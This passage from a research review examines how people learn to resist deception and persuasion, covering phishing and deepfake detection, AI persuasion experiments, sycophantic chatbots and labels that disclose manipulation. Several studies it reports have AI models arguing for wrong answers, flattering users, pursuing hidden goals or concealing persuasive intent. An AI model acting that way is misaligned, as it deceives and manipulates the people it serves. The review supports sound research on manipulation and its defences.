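The results at 1 percent are also rather coarse because there were only three attacks per person, and a later attempt to repeat them failed. Wei's master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (2023), used real emails, and more of them, with phishing at 1, 3, 5 or 20 percent. Phishing emails impersonate someone trustworthy to steal passwords or other private information. Neither misses nor the criterion differed significantly between the groups. Wei did not record how fluent the participants were in English, which could have obscured an effect, but the result is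 a good reason not to assume that findings about luggage apply as strongly to email.

Training experiments give firmer evidence that experience with phishing changes how suspicious people are. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on emails of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were phishing. Everyone was tested before and after on emails of which 20 percent were phishing, so any difference between the groups afterwards had to come from what they had seen in training. *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, by Cranford, Singh and colleagues, reports that each test had ten emails and the training had 40, and that people learned whether they were right after each training email but not during the tests. Those who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it afterwards, but they also mistook more genuine emails for phishing.

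In signal detection terms, their criterion had fallen but their sensitivity had not changed. Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) repeated the experiment in *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?* with nearly 300 new participants, who lost a point for each wrong answer. The results were much the same. People trained on 25 percent phishing became slightly less suspicious than before, while the other two groups became more suspicious and more overconfident, although they were no better at telling phishing from genuine emails.

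Cranford and colleagues explain the pattern with a computer model of memory. It classifies each new email by comparing it with stored emails, giving more weight to those with similar wording. After training with a lot of phishing, a larger share of the stored emails are scams, so the model is more likely to classify any new email as a scam, even though it has no rule about prevalence or about which features indicate a scam.

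The model matched the volunteers only when the researchers started it with equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails. When they started it with mostly genuine ones, as in a real inbox, it classified too many emails as genuine. The researchers suggest that scams may stand out in memory, or that people in an experiment about phishing may expect to see some. If the second explanation is right, laboratory results exaggerate how many scams people would notice at home.

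People miss a larger share of deepfakes, which are videos falsified with AI, often by changing a person's face, when the fakes are rare. In *Artifact magnification on deepfake videos increases human detection and subjective confidence* (Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, 2023), viewers caught 73 percent of the fakes when half the videos were fake. A separate group of 180 viewers caught 55 percent when a fifth were fake. That was a larger drop than from cutting the videos to two seconds, blurring them, or making viewers count digits while watching. Those three changes made fakes harder to tell from real videos. When fakes were rare, viewers could still tell the two apart about as well, but they wanted more obvious signs of tampering before calling a video fake.

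When fakes were rare, the viewers were much less trusting than an ideal observer would have been. Sensitivity in this experiment was about 1.3, lower than in the worked example. If missing a fake and doubting a real video were equally bad, an ideal observer with that sensitivity would catch about 74 percent of fakes when half the videos were fake, almost exactly the share the viewers caught, but only about 33 percent when a fifth were fake. The viewers may have thought it worse to miss a fake than to doubt a real video, or they may have been slow to notice how rare the fakes were. Either way, deceivers gained less from rarity than the simple theory predicts.

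### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Other experiments have found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked them whether each dot was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers began to make blue dots rarer for some of the students, who then started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Students for whom blue dots stayed equally common did not change how they judged the dots.

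The same thing happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. In another study, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific experiments. As unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this *prevalence-induced concept change*, in which people widen a category as examples of it become rare. Telling participants that blue dots would become rarer did not prevent it, nor did asking and paying them to be consistent.

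If this applies to deception, a person who sees fewer scams would begin to suspect honest emails with clumsy wording and would catch more of the scams that remain. The effect also seems to work in reverse, since participants called fewer of the borderline dots blue when Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common. If people judge deceptions the same way, they might excuse mild exaggerations when gross ones are common, and mild exaggeration would then work better as deception became more common.

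Lyu and colleagues, including Levari and Wolfe, tried to find out why the two lines of research disagreed. Volunteers in the earlier dot experiments never learned whether their answers were right, so the team had each volunteer judge 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 with none. In each run, half of the first 200 dots were blue, but only a tenth of the remaining 400 were.

Once blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback, as in the luggage searches, and more dots blue if they didn't. Their ability to tell blue dots from the others stayed nearly the same in both cases. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback first did not widen the category when they later did the version without it. They seemed to keep the criterion they had just learned.

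In the researchers' explanation, people who get no feedback may notice that they are saying "blue" less often, but they can't tell whether blue dots have become rare or they have become too strict. If they suspect they have become too strict, they relax their standard. People who get feedback can see their mistakes. When blue dots are rare, most of the dots they could misjudge aren't blue, so false alarms make up more of their errors, and they respond by becoming stricter.

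Later experiments give stronger evidence for what happens with feedback than for what happens without it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected judgments from 803 people, many of them medical students, who used a phone app to decide whether pictures of skin showed cancer or a harmless mole. With feedback, their criterion for calling a picture cancer was clearly higher when cancer was rare. Without feedback, it was very slightly lower, a difference that could easily be chance.

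Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls. Rarity led to more misses when people received feedback. Without feedback, it had no reliable effect on misses but led to more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues also describe search tasks, including one about road hazards, in which removing feedback eliminated the usual shift toward misses without reversing it. Across the studies they combined, the shift was larger when people received feedback after every answer.

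Feedback may matter partly because it tells people how common their target is. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were less likely to report a fracture when fractures were rare, while novices were more likely to. Experts may have a steadier idea of what a fracture looks like, so they may be less inclined to doubt their standards when they go a long time without seeing one.

An experiment on deepfakes fits the same pattern. In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) gave 1,006 people 20 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, of which either 4 or 16 were fabricated. Participants learned which were real only at the end. Those who saw 4 fabrications were about 6 percentage points more likely to recognise each one than those who saw 16, and about 7 points more likely to doubt a real speech. Josephs and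 colleagues, by contrast, gave feedback after every video and found that people missed deepfakes more often when they were rare.

The two deepfake experiments also differed in other ways. One used short clips of faces, with either a fifth or half of them fake. The other used political speeches, which some people only read or heard, with either a fifth or four fifths of them fake. So comparing the experiments can't prove that feedback caused their different results, though Lyu and colleagues' results make that likely. Together, the experiments suggest that rarity helps deceivers when people learn how accurate their judgments are, and that without this feedback, rarity makes little difference or makes people somewhat more suspicious.

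### Deceptions that nobody discovers

Outside the laboratory, most people get feedback on only some of their judgments. A buyer learns whether a seller's promise was true when the parcel does or doesn't arrive, but someone who believes a friend's false excuse for missing dinner probably never finds out. According to *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, studies of everyday life show that people fail to discover most of the deceptions they encounter.

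People also often learn about their false alarms but not their misses. Airport screeners who suspect a bag can open it and see at once whether they were right, but, as Wolfe points out, they probably get no feedback when they miss a weapon, which is the more serious mistake. The same can happen with email. Someone who deletes a genuine invoice will hear from the supplier, but someone who gives away a password may notice nothing for months, and then may not know which email was responsible. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people raise their criterion because they see their false alarms. If so, people who see their false alarms but not their misses should become too trusting.

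An undiscovered deception may be worse than no feedback, because it looks to the victim like one more honest message. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which volunteers searching for rare targets were falsely told that they had missed some. The volunteers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Undiscovered deceptions should have the opposite effect and make people less suspicious, because people mistake their misses for correct judgments, although Schwark and colleagues didn't test this.

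Suppose again that the trust threshold is 10%, meaning that believing messages is worthwhile until 10% of them are deceptive. If 30% are deceptive but people discover only a quarter of the deceptions, they know of 7.5 in every 100 messages. That is below the threshold, so they go on believing, even though every 100 messages bring them a gain of 70 and a loss of 270. The true share would have to reach 40% before the share they knew about reached 10%. How much power deception loses as it becomes common therefore depends on how many deceptions people discover as well as how many they receive.

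Another problem is that most of these experiments ask people whether something is fake, which real deceivers are careful not to do. In a further experiment, Groh and colleagues didn't mention fakes and asked 200 people what came to mind after each speech. About 32 percent of the responses to fabricated videos with sound expressed suspicion that the video was fake, compared with 6 percent for real ones. In the earlier experiment that varied how common fabrications were, they asked directly, and people correctly judged about 74 percent of the fabricated videos with sound.

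*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports something similar for videos of Tom Cruise. Viewers who received no warning were no more likely to notice anything odd when one of the videos was a deepfake. Other viewers were warned that at least one of five videos was fake, but not told what to look for. More than three quarters of them failed to pick out the one deepfake. Of those who chose a single video, 61 percent chose a real one.

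This limits what the prevalence experiments can show about ordinary life. They measure how suspicious people are once they are thinking about deception. Someone scrolling through videos at home may not be judging whether the videos are real, and then a change in the criterion makes no difference. Detection depends instead on how often something prompts the person to ask whether a video is real, which presumably happens more often as people discover more deceptions and hear about them from others.

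When people do learn how common something is, the effect can last. In Wolfe's skin cancer study, judging a set of pictures with feedback changed people's criterion for reporting cancer in the next set. They became readier to report it if it had been common and less ready if it had been rare. The effect was no weaker after a longer gap, which could extend to another day. A set without feedback had no significant effect on the next one. This suggests that the deceptions people discover do most to change their later judgments, even if they miss many more.

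But a discovered deception can also make people doubt honest messages. In the experiment where Groh and colleagues did not mention fakes, some participants started with a deepfake that most people noticed, while others saw it at the end. Seeing it first made people about 6 percentage points more likely to suspect the real speeches. It also made them about 7 points more likely to suspect the fabricated ones, though that increase could be due to chance.

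## How people learn to recognise a tactic

The volunteers who trained on many phishing emails became more suspicious of both scams and genuine emails. A person who learns to recognise a particular tactic can do better by doubting only the messages that use it.

### Four steps and how each can fail

Suppose a garage tells every customer that their brake pads are about to fail. A driver hears this in spring and pays for new pads. When she hears it again in autumn, she notices that the warning seems to come with every visit. She takes the car to another mechanic, who finds the pads nearly new. After that she mostly ignores what the garage says about her brakes.

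She has met the tactic repeatedly, noticed a pattern, linked it to a bad outcome, and then given messages of that kind less weight, which is called discounting. She now has persuasion knowledge about the garage, much as online shoppers have it about countdown clocks.

Any of these steps can fail. If she uses a different garage each time, she may never hear the warning twice from the same people. If the garage warns her about brakes in spring and tyres in autumn, she may see no pattern or a false one, such as that mechanics in clean overalls are dishonest. If she never asks a second mechanic, she is grateful to the garage for her working brakes. Even if she knows that the garage exaggerates, she may still pay, because failing brakes can kill her.

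The steps can also come in a different order. She might discover the fraud first and only then recall the earlier warnings, or a friend might tell her about the garage before she has ever been there.

### An AI persuader that lost ground

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, first posted in May 2025 and since revised) shows much of this process within a single quiz. The researchers gave 888 people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some people took the quiz alone. Others discussed each question by text with a partner, who was either another participant, paid for persuading them, or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and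 that the advice might not help.

People chose the answer Claude argued for 68 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for human persuaders. When the answer was wrong, they chose it 46 percent of the time with Claude and 35 percent with humans. People who took the quiz alone got about 70 percent of the questions right, while those Claude was trying to mislead got 55 percent right.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank from about 13 percentage points at the start of the quiz. Claude lost about 1 point with each further question, while the humans' results did not decline. On that trend, Claude was still about 4 points ahead at the tenth question. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 began about 7 points above the earlier human persuaders and lost about 0.8 points per question, so it ended roughly level with them.

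The decline was much steeper when the AI argued for a wrong answer:

| Persuader | Change per question when arguing for the right answer | Change per question when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.45 points | −1.58 points |
| DeepSeek v3 | −0.43 points | −1.29 points |
| Humans | +0.24 points | −0.03 points |

Only the two large declines, for AI models arguing for wrong answers, were statistically significant. They account for about three quarters of each model's total loss.

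Claude's false arguments lost force more than three times as fast as its true ones, which suggests that quiz takers were getting better at rejecting bad arguments. They might instead have stopped reading Claude's messages, since it wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders, but then its true and false arguments should have lost force at similar rates. Someone who ignored Claude would still pick the right answer about 70 percent of the time, and so would seem to follow 70 percent of its true arguments and 30 percent of its false ones. The real averages were 89 and 46 percent, so ignoring Claude would lower both figures by a similar amount, between 15 and 20 points.

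Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers went along with the AI less often after they had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one. These people had probably noticed that the argument was bad. The rate fell from 72.6 to 60.5 percent for Claude and from 67.0 to 57.4 percent for DeepSeek.

Part of that drop would have happened anyway, because people were following the AI less with every question. People who know many answers are also harder to persuade in general, but that should be equally true of people with a human partner, and their compliance barely changed, from 60.0 to 59.1 percent.

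Claude's confidence may be one reason a bad argument was more damaging for it than for a person, although the experiment did not test this. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" at a higher rate than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of these words won over more people. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people believed confident advisers at first but lost faith in them once the advisers proved wrong.

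Fatigue with repeated phrases can't easily explain why only the AI models became less persuasive. Claude's vocabulary was as varied at the end of the quiz as at the beginning. About 45 percent of the words in its messages were ones it had already used with the same person, compared with 43 percent for human persuaders, whose rate rose faster.

Repeated ways of arguing might explain it better. When the researchers had a later Claude model count repetitive sentence patterns and rhetorical habits, it found an average of 3.1 per conversation for humans, 5.3 for Claude and 5.7 for DeepSeek. But the AI models also wrote much more, which gave them more room to repeat themselves. They presumably had the same habits when they argued for right answers, yet those arguments lost little of their persuasive power. Perhaps a recognisable style only hurts a persuader once people have learned that it can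 accompany a wrong answer.

The experiment covered ten questions in one sitting, so it can't show whether the decline would continue the next day or level off. The researchers had not planned the analysis of question order in advance, and both models date from 2024. About half the arguments were false throughout, so the results show that people can learn from repeated exposure to false arguments, but not what happens when a tactic becomes more common.

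### Learning what to look for

A quiz taker who knows the answer can tell that an argument is wrong. But people often have only a message's style to judge it by, and they can easily rely on the wrong clue.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, each pair with one passage written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants had to say which was the human's. Some, chosen at random, learned the answer after every pair, and the rest learned their results only at the end. Those with immediate feedback were right 65.1 percent of the time and improved as they went along. The others did not improve, and their 55.4 percent accuracy was only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

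The feedback showed which passage a human had written but not how to tell, so people had to find the clues themselves. Many started with mistaken ideas, and they tended to assume that the passage they found easier to read was the human one. Those without feedback relied on this assumption more heavily. A few people in that group were wrong most of the time, apparently because they kept following a bad rule. People without feedback did worst on the answers they were most confident about, getting them right less often than if they had guessed.

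Some people nevertheless become very good at spotting AI text without formal feedback. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who often wrote or edited with AI and asked them to judge whether each of 300 English articles was written by a human or by AI. Half were written by AI models. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article. The researchers gave them no training and never told them which articles they had misjudged.

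Four other people, who did not use AI or used it only for tasks other than writing, judged 60 of the articles. They labelled 57 percent of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, which is little better than guessing. They still rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words AI models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does.

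Their daily work had probably given them the feedback that the experiment did not. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a draft knows that AI wrote it, so every draft is a labelled example of AI writing. Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they spotted it, but they asked about AI use of any kind, and their passages were only about 100 words long.

The evidence that people learn to spot AI writing by using AI is still weak. Russell and colleagues tested only nine people, and they recruited four of them for having similar backgrounds to one person who had already done very well. People who are already good at judging prose may also be more likely to take jobs that involve writing with AI.

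These readers' knowledge was also partly specific to certain models. One reader, who relied heavily on typical AI words, wrongly labelled 30 percent of the human articles as AI in the batch that mixed them with articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another had caught at least 87 percent of the AI articles in each earlier batch, but caught only 17 percent of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when the researchers had o1-Pro disguise its style. The other readers did well enough that the majority vote stayed almost perfect, but a person can stop recognising a sender's work when the sender's habits change.

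### Learning that the advice was wrong

Readers who can tell that AI wrote a message have no reason to doubt it unless they have learned that such messages mislead. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people learn this. Participants answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on the adviser.

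When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for one that had always been wrong. When they did not see the answers, the rates were 38 percent and 48 percent respectively, and the difference was not reliable. People relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

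This seems to conflict with the quiz experiment, in which people were harder to mislead if they were already confident of the right answer. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues chose questions that students answered correctly only 47 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while Liu and colleagues' quiz takers got about 70 percent right on their own. To catch a bad adviser without help, a person has to know some of the answers rather than guess. People often ask an AI for advice because they don't know the answer themselves.

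Feedback may also have taught people only that the adviser was usually right or usually wrong, and nothing about how a misleading argument works. In another of the experiments, some participants got no conversation, only a line stating which answer the AI said was correct. The adviser's track record mattered about as much for these hints as for full conversations. Knowing one adviser's track record would not protect people from a different adviser that used the same arguments.

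Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success in those conversations, and its harms are hard to trace. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) reported five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In the longest, they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to different kinds of AI or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. One version affirmed whatever they thought, and another stayed neutral and offered several perspectives.

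People with the flattering AI felt more understood from the start than those with the neutral AI, and the feeling grew faster over the three weeks. Other ratings, such as how good they felt after a conversation, stayed level or fell slightly. There was little sign that people were learning to discount the flattery.

Yet the flattery also left these people slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 in the neutral group. Comparing hundreds of people revealed the difference, but no participant could have noticed it alone, because the disappointment came in conversations with friends and family, and nobody knows how satisfied they would have been without the AI.

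Repeated contact can even build trust in a chatbot that doesn't flatter. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session and felt closer to it, whichever version they used. So whether people become more or less wary depends on what they find out between encounters, rather than on the number of encounters.

### Labels that point out manipulation

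Software can sometimes detect a tactic for the user. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that puts a tag under manipulative replies as they appear. If the user wants more detail, it highlights the wording, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it could serve.

Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal, and showed some of them labels that identified its manipulation. The beliefs of people who saw the labels moved 78 percent less towards that goal than those of people who did not. Early interviews help explain why. One person who tried a prototype felt that the AI was pushing but could not say how, and found that the labels made it clearer. Others recognised the manipulation without help because the first version of the AI was so blunt. These people learned little from the labels,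 so the researchers made the AI subtler for the main experiment.

The labels revealed a motive as well as a tactic, so the experiment can't show how much revealing either one alone would have helped. It also doesn't show that people learned anything lasting. Someone who resists a labelled tactic may still fall for it in an ordinary chat window without labels.

### Experiments that test one conversation

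To learn how a tactic loses power, researchers have to observe the same people as they encounter it repeatedly. Few studies of AI persuasion do this. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, including the quiz experiment, and found no overall difference between the two. Seven of their twelve comparisons used a single written message. They called for longer studies to test whether people get used to AI persuasion or whether its effects build up.

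A much larger study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), has since found that AI can be more persuasive than even expert humans, but it too was designed to measure the effect of single conversations. It included four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In most of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

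The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further. Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them remained about 4 points behind. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had chatted about an unrelated subject, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

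The AI's advantage seems to have come from how many checkable claims it made, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. It is easy to notice when someone offers many facts, but this isn't obviously a trick, because an honest and well-informed person might do the same.

People were also very bad at noticing when those facts were wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. A quiz taker may know an answer is wrong, but most people can't check dozens of claims about immigration or health policy during a chat. If they never find the errors, having more conversations may not make them more sceptical.

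Many participants came back for further conversations on other issues. The researchers adjusted their estimates for the number of earlier conversations and confirmed that the AI's lead was already present in people's first session. This is a sensible way to measure the lead, but it treats repeated exposure as something to correct for. Participants also didn't know whether each partner was a person or an AI, which made it harder for them to learn anything about AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test the effects of repeated conversations.

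The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about policy. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading doesn't show that people had become resistant, because someone whose opinion has drifted back may be just as easy to persuade the next time.

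Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI persuasion might be self-limiting if people began to dismiss arguments they recognised as AI-written. They consider the evidence for this weak, because labelling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. The labels that Smith and colleagues tested gave people a better reason for doubt by identifying a tactic and a hidden aim.

A tactic's success in a first conversation overstates its lasting power if people learn to discount it, as they did with Claude's arguments for wrong quiz answers, and understates its power if it gains trust over time, as flattery seems to. *Tailored to you* cites surveys in which about a quarter of American adults and more than half of British adults said they used AI every day, so even in a first conversation, people in recent experiments may already know a chatbot's manner well. They probably have less experience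 of one that has been told to change their minds.

Studies that follow people for longer have their own difficulties. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. After each conversation, they reported how much their opinions had changed. The researchers told the models to point out flaws in people's reasoning and keep to the subject, but did not tell them to use a particular persuasion tactic. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four conversations. If people who found the AI tiresome or untrustworthy were more likely to leave, the results from those who remained would make its influence look more durable than it was.

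## Tactics that keep working after they are known

A driver can know that her garage exaggerates and still pay for new brake pads. Noticing a tactic is *recognition*, and not being swayed by it is *resistance*. If recognition often fails to produce resistance, a tactic could become familiar to everybody and lose little of its power. This may well happen, since some tactics have lasted for decades or even centuries. But it is hard to tell whether a given tactic has lasted despite being recognized or because people fail to recognize it.

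### Labels on AI messages

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved support for the policies by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw a label, 92 percent believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on how much people's opinions changed, how accurate they found the message, or whether they would share it.

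Some other experiments have found a penalty for AI authorship. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, describes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a person. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. But people who rate a source lower don't necessarily resist its influence. In another experiment in the 2024 survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

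It isn't obvious that people should have resisted. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in their messages by hand, so telling readers that an AI wrote a message didn't reveal anything wrong with it. A fairer test would disclose something that gives people reason to doubt the message.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports such a test, run in July 2026, in which 1,500 British adults chatted with an AI model that argued for one of 60 policies. The model was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent notice, in the European Union's official design, that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice and the model's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

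Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label and by 13.1 points with the AI notice. When people could read the instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were barely angrier.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the plain notice failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 percent of each group, including those who saw no label, said so afterwards. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues only 31 percent of the people who saw no label thought an AI had written the message. The label there gave most readers new information and still made no difference. People probably care little about authorship unless they can learn something from it about the sender's aims or honesty.

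The remaining 6.3 points may reflect a reasonable response to the chatbot's arguments rather than a failure to resist them. A juror who knows that a lawyer is paid to take one side may still reasonably be swayed by the lawyer's evidence. The experiment also required everyone to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, whereas people who see such a disclosure in a real campaign could leave. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the disclosure might lose force as people get used to seeing it.

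### Warnings about flattery and targeted advertisements

Flattery is a harder case, because people can be told that a chatbot is flattering them and still enjoy it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that the researchers had told to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a version with the added warning that this can harm relationships and well-being.

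Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but neither reliably made them less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or make amends. People who were warned still felt just as understood and cared for, and those feelings may account for much of flattery's effect.

This gap between recognition and resistance may be smaller than it looks. The warnings lowered trust and perceived objectivity by only 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, which could be chance, but the true drop could also be about 0.2. So the warnings may have had a similar, small effect on all three measures. Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the results can't show how much of the flattery's influence survived. Even people who ignored the chatbot's praise completely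 would still have had their own opinion of the quarrel, which was probably that they were in the right.

Warnings about targeted advertising have also had little effect. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) studied microtargeting, the tailoring of messages to people's personal characteristics. They chose people who scored high or low on openness to experience, a personality trait, and showed each of them 15 political advertisements that had run on Facebook. Ten suited the person's score, and five of those ten came with a pop-up warning that the advertisement seemed tailored to appeal to them. Across three studies with 1,767 people, participants rated the targeted advertisements as more persuasive than the others, and the researchers judged the effect of the pop-up to be practically zero.

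That judgment of the pop-up is a little too negative. The advantage of targeting was only 0.15 to 0.22 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted any change smaller than about 0.13 points as negligible. By that standard, a pop-up could remove more than half of the advantage and still count as having no effect. Their estimates imply that it removed about 12, 22 and 37 percent in the three studies, although only the last result was statistically significant, and only barely.

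Carrella and colleagues suggest that some people may have taken the pop-up warning as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. The warning gave them no reason to think the advertisement was false, and learning why they are seeing a style they like does not make it unpleasant.

### Defaults that people know about

A default, the option that takes effect if a person doesn't choose another, can influence people even when they are told about it. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017), in *Warning*, tested this with a hypothetical version of the form on which people record which medical treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told participants about the default either before or after they filled in the form, and let them revise their choices. The default still influenced what participants chose, contrary to critics' argument that defaults work only because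 people don't notice them and so should fail once disclosed.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. A nudge changes how choices are presented to steer people without forbidding anything or offering them money. Disclosing the nudges did not weaken their effect on behaviour, and even seemed to strengthen it. The strengthening disappeared when the researchers kept only studies that also had a group with no nudge, which is needed to measure the effect of the nudge itself. The evidence is narrow, because defaults account for 88 percent of the results, a few research teams dominate, and nearly all the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

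People may go along with a default because they take it as advice. Following advice from someone who knows the subject is often sensible, and it saves effort. *Nudgeability* describes experiments on a hypothetical choice of university courses, in which preselected courses had more influence when people learned that the university administration had selected them. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, found that people complied more with online defaults when disclosure about the default was volunteered.

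So a default is not always an exploit, and we can learn little about deceptive tactics from the fact that it still works after disclosure. A travel website that preselects expensive insurance is a better example of an exploit. Telling customers that the box is already ticked would be like telling them that an AI wrote the page, whereas telling them that the website earns a large commission on the insurance would be more like showing them the chatbot's instructions, and might have a similar effect.

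### Claims that seem truer when repeated

The effect of repetition seems to contradict the idea that tactics weaken with use. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), students rated how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session, and the students grew more confident in those, whether they were true or false, but not in the others.

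Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to take in, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. Knowing the facts protects people only partly. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer. One statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

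However, these experiments test what happens when a claim becomes common, not when a tactic does. Suppose a person hears slogans 1,000 times a month. If ten companies each repeat one slogan, the person hears each slogan 100 times, and all ten become familiar. If 1,000 companies adopt the same tactic, the person hears each slogan once, and none has much of an advantage. Repetition can therefore make a claim more believable, yet become less useful to each company as more companies use it. This loss comes from crowding and would occur even if nobody became more sceptical.

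The benefit of repeating a claim also shrinks with use. *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) found that when trivia statements were repeated up to 27 times, belief rose most at the second encounter and by less and less after that. *Unveiling the Truth* (Nadarevic and Aßfalg, 2017) found that warning people about the illusory truth effect reduced it but did not eliminate it.

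To find out whether repetition becomes less persuasive as people encounter more of it, researchers would have to test new claims on people who have met many repeated claims and people who have met few. There is some reason to expect little difference between the groups, because a statement that feels true only from familiarity feels much like one that is true, so people get few chances to learn from their mistakes.

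### Asking for too much first

In 1975 the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues published a study in which research assistants stopped people on a university campus and asked them to take a group of juvenile delinquents to the zoo for a day, unpaid. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Door in the Face Technique*, 83 percent refused. The assistants first asked other people to counsel young offenders, also unpaid, for two hours a week for at least two years. After these people refused, the assistants asked them about the zoo trip, and about half agreed.

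The usual explanation is that people feel they should answer a concession with one of their own. When someone gives up a large request and makes a smaller one, refusing again seems unfair.

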